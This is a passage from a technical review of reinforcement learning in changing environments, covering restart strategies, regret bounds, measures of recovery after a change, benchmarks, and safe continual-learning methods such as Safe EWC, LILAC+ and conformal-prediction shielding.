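As a rough example, suppose there are ten arms ($A = 10$) and a million steps ($T = 10^6$), and each check of a poor arm loses 1 unit of reward. An agent that knows the arms won't change loses about 10. An agent that makes $R$ checks revisits each arm every $10T/R$ steps, so it may miss an improvement for that long. An agent that knows one arm may improve does best with about 3,200 checks, which limits the loss from checking and the loss from missing an improvement to about 3,200 each. An agent that doesn't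 know whether an arm may improve can't match both the 10 and the 3,200. Its best compromise, about 180 checks, makes its loss roughly 18 times that of the informed agent in either case. Zhang proved that this factor must grow at least in proportion to $(T/A)^{1/4}$.

When rewards are noisy, the agent has to try poor arms repeatedly to learn which is best. Those trials can also help it detect changes in the environment, which helps explain why not knowing the rate of change hurts performance less in this setting.

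### Restarts that keep part of the old knowledge

A full restart discards good estimates along with outdated ones. *Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* modifies RestartQ-UCB in three ways.

A partial restart raises each entry in the value table only as far as the environment could have changed. If an entry is 3 and the true value can have risen by at most 2, the agent resets the entry to 5. This leaves far less overestimation to correct than a reset to the maximum of 20. The method requires knowing the variation budget, which limits how much the environment can change.

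An adaptive restart happens only if it is likely to pay. The agent records what it earned while first learning, $r_L$, the most it has earned in a window of the same length, $r_B$, and what it earns now, $r_C$. With $n$ windows left in the run, it restarts if

$$n\,r_C < r_L + (n-1)\,r_B.$$

If these rewards are 200, 900 and 600, a restart is worthwhile when at least three windows remain. The rule can be applied only if the length of the run is known. It would also miss the reopened road, since the reward from the detour never falls.

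Selective restarts combine the two ideas and change only the entries along paths where the agent has noticed a difference. In two simulated environments, the best variants reduced dynamic regret by 74% and 91% compared with RestartQ-UCB. These results come from small problems and don't include a new regret bound for the modified algorithms.

### A small change can require a new solution

An agent that knows exactly what has changed may still need a lot of computation to adapt. In *The complexity of non-stationary reinforcement learning*, Papadimitriou and Peng (2023) considered the smallest possible change to an MDP's dynamics, where some probability moves from one next state to another for one action in one state. The algorithm is told about the change and only has to update an approximate value for the starting state.

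They proved that, in the worst case, each such update takes time close to

$$S \times A \times H,$$

averaged over a long sequence of updates. An MDP with a million states, ten actions and 100 steps could thus require on the order of a billion operations after a single probability changes. The proof relies on the strong exponential time hypothesis, a widely accepted conjecture that certain logic problems have no algorithm much faster than trying every combination. If updates were much cheaper, one could use them to solve a hard problem about overlapping sets faster than the conjecture allows.

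The paper presents this as support for restarting, because if repairing the old solution takes almost as much work as computing a new one, the agent may as well start again. Adding a new action is much easier, and the update time depends on the horizon and the required accuracy rather than on the number of states. One likely reason is that a new action can raise the value of a state but never lower it.

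The hard example is an artificial MDP built so that changes midway through an episode affect the best choice at the start. Papadimitriou and Peng themselves caution that a worst case is never conclusive in deep learning. In many real environments, a change has only local effects, as when a slippery tile matters only to routes that cross it. An agent can also learn much of what it needs in advance, as RMA's policy does for the contexts its training covers.

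### Planning for the worst drift within a speed limit

An agent may know how fast its environment can change without knowing how it will change. *Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes, a Worst-Case Approach using Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Lecarpentier and Rachelson, 2019) assumes a known Lipschitz limit on the speed of change, as described in the opening section. The agent has an accurate model of the current environment but no forecast of how it will change. Unlike a variation budget, this limit rules out sudden jumps but allows the environment to drift forever.

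Their algorithm, RATS, searches a tree of possible futures like a chess program. At the agent's turns it picks the best action, and at nature's turns it picks the worst drift that the limit allows. For a moment $k$ steps ahead, it lowers the expected reward by

$$k\,L_R,$$

where $L_R$ is the most the expected reward can change per step. It also moves probability towards the worst next state, by an amount that grows with $k$. The agent then takes the first action of the best plan, observes how the environment has actually changed, and plans again.

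In the test, an agent on a grid could cross a bridge to a near goal on the right or a farther one on the left. Both bridges were safe at first, but one or both became slippery over time, and a fall into a hole earned −1. An agent that planned as if nothing would change always went right, which worked well if the left bridge became slippery and badly if the right one did. RATS went left because the right-hand route could become dangerous. Its average return depended much less on which bridge changed, and it had the highest average return over the worst 5% of runs. By that measure, it even beat an agent that knew in advance how the bridges would change, because that agent maximised its average return over all runs.

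RATS thus guarantees a minimum return without having to detect a change. However, it is more cautious than necessary when the drift turns out to be harmless, and it needs a great deal of computation. The search tree grows in proportion to $(SA)^d$, where $S$ is the number of states, $A$ the number of actions and $d$ the number of steps it looks ahead. With 20 states, four actions and the six steps used in the test, the tree has up to about 260 billion branches.

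### From tables to deep networks

Most of these guarantees become meaningless on problems far smaller than a real robot's, which has infinitely many states if its joint angles vary continuously. For 100 states, four actions, episodes of 20 steps, ten changes and a million episodes, DARLING's rate gives a loss of 5.7 million out of a possible 20 million, ignoring constants and logarithms. With 10,000 states, it gives 57 million, which is more than the total reward available.

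Some theorems avoid counting states by assuming that similar situations behave alike. Zhou and colleagues assume that rewards and transitions are weighted sums of $d$ known features, so their bounds depend on $d$ instead of $S$. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Control under Time-Varying Dynamics* (2026) extends variation budgets to continuous control by assuming that the dynamics are smooth. *SkillShift-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use websites, includes a regret theorem of the same type, in which average regret for a problem of fixed size vanishes only when the total variation grows more slowly than the number of episodes.

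A deep network doesn't fit these assumptions, because it learns its own features and they change during training. Resetting a network also discards everything it has learned about balance and movement, whereas an agent can often relearn a table's estimates in a few thousand episodes. But a network that keeps its old weights can lose the ability to learn, as happened with the simulated ant in the previous section. The theorems leave out this risk, which tables don't have. Partial restarts are therefore closer to what deep networks need than full ones, though the bounds that justify partial restarts apply only to tables.

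The lower bounds apply more readily to deep networks. A deep network that learns only from reward needs as many trials as any other learner to detect a small advantage in noisy rewards. It can do better only if it has prior information about which changes are more likely. Pretraining can provide this information, which helps explain how LocoFormer could recover from a locked knee within seconds, although no general theorem guarantees such a fast recovery.

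## How well does an agent perform, and how safely, just after a change?

Agents usually perform worse and break more safety rules just after a change, but few benchmarks measure this period separately. In tests from 2026, safety constraints prevented most violations, but the agents lost much of their reward. Some newer methods adjust the constraints to the context, so they depend on an estimate of the context that is least reliable just when it changes.

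Average return can hide how an agent performs just after a change. Suppose two agents each run for 120 episodes in an environment that changes every 20 episodes, or five times in all. A perfect agent would earn 10 per episode. Agent A earns 2 in each of the first five episodes after every change and 10 otherwise. Agent B adjusts immediately to the first four changes but earns nothing after the fifth. Both agents collect 1,000, which is 200 less than a perfect agent, so they have the same average return and the same dynamic regret. But if the environment stopped changing, A would keep earning 10 per episode and B would keep earning nothing.

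### Four measures of recovery

The depth of the drop in performance is the average return before the change minus the lowest return after it. Recovery time is how long performance takes to get back to an acceptable level. Safety violations during recovery need a separate count, as the table shows for a hypothetical robot that falls once in every bad episode.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
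| Total return | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Depth of the worst drop | 8 | 10 |
| Longest recovery time | 5 episodes | no recovery |
| Falls | 25 | 20 |

Agent A recovers every time but falls more often. If each fall could destroy the robot, B might be the better choice.

The fourth measure is performance when earlier conditions return. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) defines forgetting as the reward at the end of one visit to a task minus the reward at the start of the next visit. For example, if a robot earns a reward of 10 on ice at the end of one winter and 4 when ice first returns the next winter, its forgetting is 6.

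Recovery time depends on what performance counts as acceptable. Run and Ding also suggest adding up the return over a fixed number of steps after the change. This sum needs no performance target, but it can't distinguish a short, deep drop from a long, shallow one.

### Five kinds of change in one grid

Wibowo and colleagues tested whether the same algorithm recovers equally well from different kinds of change. Their agents moved through a 30-by-30 grid with ten obstacles and a goal. After episode 250 of 400, the researchers changed one part of the interaction, and the agents kept learning. The algorithms were DQN, which learns from stored experience, and A2C and PPO, which learn from fresh data. The table gives the lowest success rate after the change and the final success rate, as percentages averaged over five runs.

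| Change | DQN (96 before) | A2C (81 before) | PPO (73 before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent starts on a different side | 29 → 48 | 58 → 81 | 33 → 62 |
| View displaced by one cell | 17 → 61 | 33 → 65 | 54 → 90 |
| Network outputs rounded | 72 → 77 | 76 → 78 | 75 → 83 |
| Obstacles start to move | 66 → 91 | 41 → 44 | 29 → 40 |
| Reward values altered | 46 → 68 | 53 → 61 | 50 → 62 |

DQN almost fully recovered when the obstacles began to move, while PPO ended far below its earlier level. When the view was displaced, PPO finished higher than it had been before the change, and DQN dropped to 17%. Testing only one of these changes would therefore have given a misleading ranking. Results varied widely between runs, so the smaller differences mean little. PPO was also still improving when the change came, which makes its recovery look better relative to DQN's.

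Some of the study's other measures are hard to interpret. Each success rate is an average over the latest 50 episodes, so one episode can change it by at most two percentage points. The measure of immediate impact compares two successive rates, so it stays close to zero even if the agent suddenly fails completely. Recovery time is the number of episodes needed to reach a 90% success rate, which PPO had not reached on average before the change. A run counts as 0 episodes if it needed no recovery and as 150 if it never recovered. PPO's mean of 90 episodes after the reward change could therefore come from three runs that never recovered and two that needed no recovery.

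Wibowo and colleagues also combine several measures into a shift adaptation score:

$$\frac{\sqrt{F E}}{1 + \frac{T}{H}(1-G)(1-E)}.$$

Here $E$ is the success rate at the end, $T/H$ is recovery time as a fraction of the test period, and $G$ is the rise in success rate from its lowest point to the end. $F$ is the average success rate after the change, moved partway toward the average before it. The formula can give a higher score to an agent whose success rate dropped further. Suppose two agents never reach the target, have the same $F$ and both end at 0.6, but one fell to 0.5 and the other to 0.1. The second agent scores about 13% higher because its $G$ is larger. The separate measures are more informative than the combined score.

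### NS-Gym, and benchmarks that cannot show recovery

*NS-Gym* (Keplinger, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extends Gymnasium, a widely used library of test environments, so that physical settings can change during a run. One function determines when a setting changes, and another determines how. Researchers can tell the agent nothing, that something has changed, or how large the change is. They can also give planning algorithms a model of the current environment, but never of its future.

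In one test, the mass of the pole in cartpole kept changing. Monte Carlo tree search, which plans by simulating many possible futures, scored 703 when it was told of the changes and 149 when it was not. PAMCTS, which combines this search with a previously learned policy, scored 1,392 with notice and 109 without at one of its settings. DDQN, a variant of DQN that relied on a pre-trained network, scored about 100 either way. Notice of a change helps little if the agent can't work out new actions quickly. It also doesn't help every planner, since AlphaZero scored 204 with notice and 251 without.

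NS-Gym's published results are average rewards per episode, so they wouldn't distinguish agent A from agent B. The toolkit does include a measure of how harmful a change is. It compares the average return of several policies, all trained before the change, in the old and new environments. The drop in return for these policies, which don't adapt, helps researchers tell whether an agent did poorly because the change was hard or because the agent was weak.

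Benchmarks that hold the context fixed within each episode, such as the Actuator Inversion Benchmark, CARL and the usual tests of meta-reinforcement learning, can't show how an agent recovers from a change mid-episode. Changes between episodes can still show how an agent that updates its weights online recovers, since the weights carry over, but they show little about a context-conditioned policy whose memory starts empty in each episode.

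Run and Ding point out that Procgen (a set of generated video games), MiniGrid (small grid worlds) and Craftax (a survival game) offer many different tasks but test recovery from a change only if researchers add changes within a run. If the policy has fixed weights, its earlier history should also remain available after the change, because clearing it removes outdated evidence that the policy would otherwise have to handle itself.

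### Why safety is hardest in this interval

Just after a change, the policy, the context estimate and the safety constraint may all still describe the old regime. Suppose a car travels at 20 metres per second and must keep at least 40 metres behind the vehicle ahead. Its stopping distance is roughly

$$\frac{v^2}{2\mu g},$$

where $v$ is its speed, $\mu$ the friction coefficient and $g$ the acceleration due to gravity. On a dry road with $\mu = 0.7$, the car stops in about 29 metres. On ice with $\mu = 0.2$, it needs about 102.

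When the road turns icy, the policy still brakes as if the road were dry, and the context encoder's history comes mostly from dry road. The 40-metre rule is also out of date, so a safety filter that checks every action against it will approve actions that lead to a crash. Correcting the context estimate fixes the filter only if the rule depends on that estimate, in which case errors in the estimate can make the rule wrong too.

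Researchers usually express safety as a limit on cost. With $C(s,a)$ for the cost of an action, the agent maximises its return subject to

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t C(s_t, a_t)\Big] \le d.$$

This is a soft constraint because it allows some violations as long as the expected total stays below $d$, whereas a hard constraint forbids every violation.

### Learning new tasks without spilling the coffee

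Coursey and colleagues tested whether agents that keep learning can respect soft constraints while their tasks change. They assumed that the changes are abrupt and that the agent knows when each one happens. Deployed agents would probably do worse, because they would have to detect the changes themselves.

The tests used three simulated environments. In the first, HalfCheetah had to run as far as possible without exceeding 3.2 metres per second, and it lost or regained a leg every million steps. In the second, a four-legged ant lost or regained two legs at a time under a similar speed limit. In the third, a robot arm closed a faucet, pushed a button and closed a drawer, then repeated the sequence, with 2 million steps for each task. A coffee mug stood in the arm's way, and the cost was the angle at which the mug tipped.

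The comparison covered eight algorithms, including two new ones based on EWC, which protects weights important to earlier tasks. Safe EWC also subtracts five times the cost from the reward. CF-EWC leaves the reward unchanged but gives less protection to weights associated with costly behaviour. In the table, forgetting is expressed as a fraction of the range of rewards or success rates, and all figures are averages over five runs.

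| Algorithm | HalfCheetah: reward | Forgetting | Cost | Arm: success | Forgetting | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, ignores cost | 2,079 | 0.24 | 7,368 | 89% | 0.44 | 112,210 |
| PPO with EWC | 2,037 | 0.24 | 6,423 | 88% | 0.37 | 130,253 |
| CPO, limits cost in each update | 1,536 | 0.59 | 496 | 85% | 0.56 | 68,818 |
| CPPO-PID, adjusts a cost penalty | 1,488 | 0.24 | 577 | 1% | −0.62 | 18,057 |
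| Safe EWC | 1,631 | 0.18 | 393 | 14% | 0.07 | 25,014 |
| CF-EWC | 2,067 | 0.22 | 6,294 | 79% | 0.51 | 126,259 |

Safe EWC had the lowest safety cost on both HalfCheetah and the ant, and on HalfCheetah it also forgot less than the other algorithms in the table. On the arm, it completed only 14% of its tasks, while CPO completed 85% at nearly three times the cost. Safe EWC also forgot little on the arm, but this is weak evidence that it retains what it learns, because it rarely succeeded in the first place. No algorithm combined high success, low cost and little forgetting on the arm.

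CPO's safety cost rose sharply when the arm switched from the faucet task to the button task, although the rule about the mug was the same in both. It rose again when the button task returned later. Safe EWC showed no such rise, but a cautious arm that seldom completes its task may also seldom come near the mug. CF-EWC's high safety costs suggest that making unsafe behaviour easier to unlearn doesn't ensure that the agent replaces it with safe behaviour.

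The two speed-limit environments are poor tests of safety during recovery, because a robot that has fallen over can't exceed a speed limit. Experience replay, which mixes old data into training, had a HalfCheetah cost of only 667, mainly because the robot hardly learned to run. The mug environment is a better test, but the costs there varied enormously, with PPO's standard deviation more than twice its mean. The reported totals also cover all of training, not just the period after each change.

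### LILAC+: constraints that follow the predicted context

Safe EWC applies one fixed penalty in every context. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints*, instead adjusts the constraints before an expected change. The method, LILAC+, takes up LILAC's idea of forecasting the context and builds three constraints from the forecast:

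1. A context-based constraint changes thresholds such as the minimum gap between cars. If the forecast is for dense traffic, the car must leave more room.
2. An adaptation-speed constraint tightens these thresholds further if the context is likely to change faster than the agent can adapt.
3. A budget constraint divides the violations still allowed over the remaining steps.

With $B$ for the remaining budget and $N$ for the number of steps left, the third constraint allows a cost at the next step of

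$$\frac{B}{N} \cdot \frac{1}{1 + \alpha R + \beta \max(0, \rho - 1)}.$$

Here $R$ is the predicted risk, $\rho$ is the required speed of adaptation divided by the speed the agent can achieve, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants. Suppose the agent has a budget of 10 for 100 steps, so its basic allowance is 0.1 per step. If $\alpha R = 1$, $\beta = 1$ and $\rho = 2$, the allowance falls to 0.033. A safety filter replaces any action that does not satisfy all three constraints.

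Tomashevskiy tested LILAC+ on a simulated car merging onto a highway while traffic density, other drivers' aggressiveness and sensor noise changed. The results are averages over 30 runs.

| Agent | Steps with a violation | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| No constraints | 165.1 | 177.6 |
| Fixed constraints | 4.76 | 119.5 |
| LILAC+ | 1.55 | 109.7 |

Fixed constraints account for about 98% of the total reduction in violations. LILAC+ removed two thirds of the remaining violations and lost another 8% of the reward. It also kept slightly less distance from other cars than the agent with fixed constraints, which suggests it timed its caution better rather than being more cautious throughout.

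The experiment hardly tests what happens when the agent misjudges the context, because LILAC+ read the current context from the simulator and only its forecast could be wrong. That forecast is based on how often one context has followed another and favours no change unless recent evidence suggests otherwise, so it is likely to miss the first change of a new kind.

If LILAC+ forecasts light traffic but dense traffic arrives, its context-based constraint permits gaps that are too small. The other two constraints offer limited protection because they use the same forecast. With no change forecast, LILAC+ does not speed up its adaptation, and the low predicted risk loosens the budget constraint. Tomashevskiy's safety argument depends on accurate estimates and forecasts, limited change, correctly built constraints and at least one available safe action. That last condition may fail if, for example,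 a car detects the ice too late to stop.

### Adjustment speed as a safety constraint

Tomashevskiy (2026) addresses the second of LILAC+'s constraints in a separate paper, *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*. He argues that a situation can be unsafe because the agent can't adapt to it in time, even if a better-prepared agent would handle it easily.

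A network forecasts the context $\Delta$ updates ahead from a context encoder's estimates $\hat c_t$. The method then computes

$$\rho_t = \frac{\lVert \hat c_{t+\Delta} - \hat c_t \rVert}{K}.$$

The top line is the size of the forecast change. The bottom line, $K$, is the largest change the method trusts the agent to handle, based on training runs in which violations soon fell to a tolerable level. If $K$ is 2 and the forecast change is 3, then $\rho_t$ is 1.5. Whenever $\rho_t$ exceeds 1, the method lowers the permitted risk from $\kappa_0$ to

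$$\kappa_0 - \lambda(\rho_t - 1),$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the response. A safety filter replaces actions above this limit with the least risky permitted action, or with a cautious fallback if none qualifies. The method can also subtract a penalty for risky actions from the reward during learning.

The tests used the same highway task with DQN and ten random seeds. The table shows the percentage of steps with a violation.

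| Version | First 1,000 steps after a switch | Steps 3,000 to 5,000 after a switch | Worst 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither mechanism | 6.9 | 7.0 | 8.4 |
| Penalty only | 5.6 | 6.0 | 4.2 |
| Filter only | 5.1 | 3.1 | 3.4 |
| Both | 4.4 | 4.0 | 5.4 |

Using both mechanisms reduced early violations by about a third. The advantage over the filter alone is within the margin of error, and the filter alone did better in the other two columns.

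These figures are weak evidence about recovery. The context had a 50% chance of switching at every step, so it lasted two steps on average and changed about 500 times in each 1,000-step window. The first column is therefore close to an overall violation rate. Even in the mildest setting tested, the context switched about every 100 steps.

The table is also inconsistent. For the penalty alone and for the filter alone, the average rate over 1,000-step windows is higher than the rate in the worst window, which is impossible. At least one column must use a different calculation from the one the paper defines. The paper also doesn't report how well the cars performed their task, so a version may have avoided violations by driving too cautiously to merge.

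A more basic weakness is that the constraint responds only to changes the agent predicts. If the network predicts no change, $\rho_t$ is close to zero and the limit stays at its normal level, even if the road is about to freeze. $K$ can also become outdated, because loss of plasticity may leave an agent slower to adapt than it was when the researchers measured $K$.

### A safety margin for wrong estimates

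One remedy is to make the filter more cautious when its predictions have recently been wrong. Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, do this without changing the policy's weights in deployment. Their model predicts the next state as a weighted sum of learned functions,

$$\hat s_{t+1} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} b_i\, g_i(s_t, a_t),$$

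and recalculates the weights $b_i$ from recent transitions. These weights also serve as the context estimate that the policy receives. The filter predicts the result of several candidate actions and rejects those that would come too close to danger, with a margin that depends on past prediction errors.

The margin comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past errors to bound the next one. To cover the next error with 95% probability, an agent with 99 past errors uses the 95th smallest as its margin. In simulated tests with varying hidden parameters, including values not used in training, the method balanced return and safety better than competing methods.

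The 95% guarantee relies on old and new errors coming from the same source, and after a sudden change they don't. Suppose the 99 past errors were small and every error after the change is large. Under the basic rule, the margin doesn't reach the size of the new errors until five of them have occurred. With 999 small past errors, it takes 52 large ones. An adaptive version of conformal prediction adjusts the threshold as errors arrive, which should shorten this delay, but it still has to observe some errors first.

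Kwon and colleagues also prove a link between prediction errors and the average rate of safety violations. They take this average over an unlimited run with one set of hidden parameters, so a burst of violations just after a change would hardly affect it, even if the consequences for the robot were serious.
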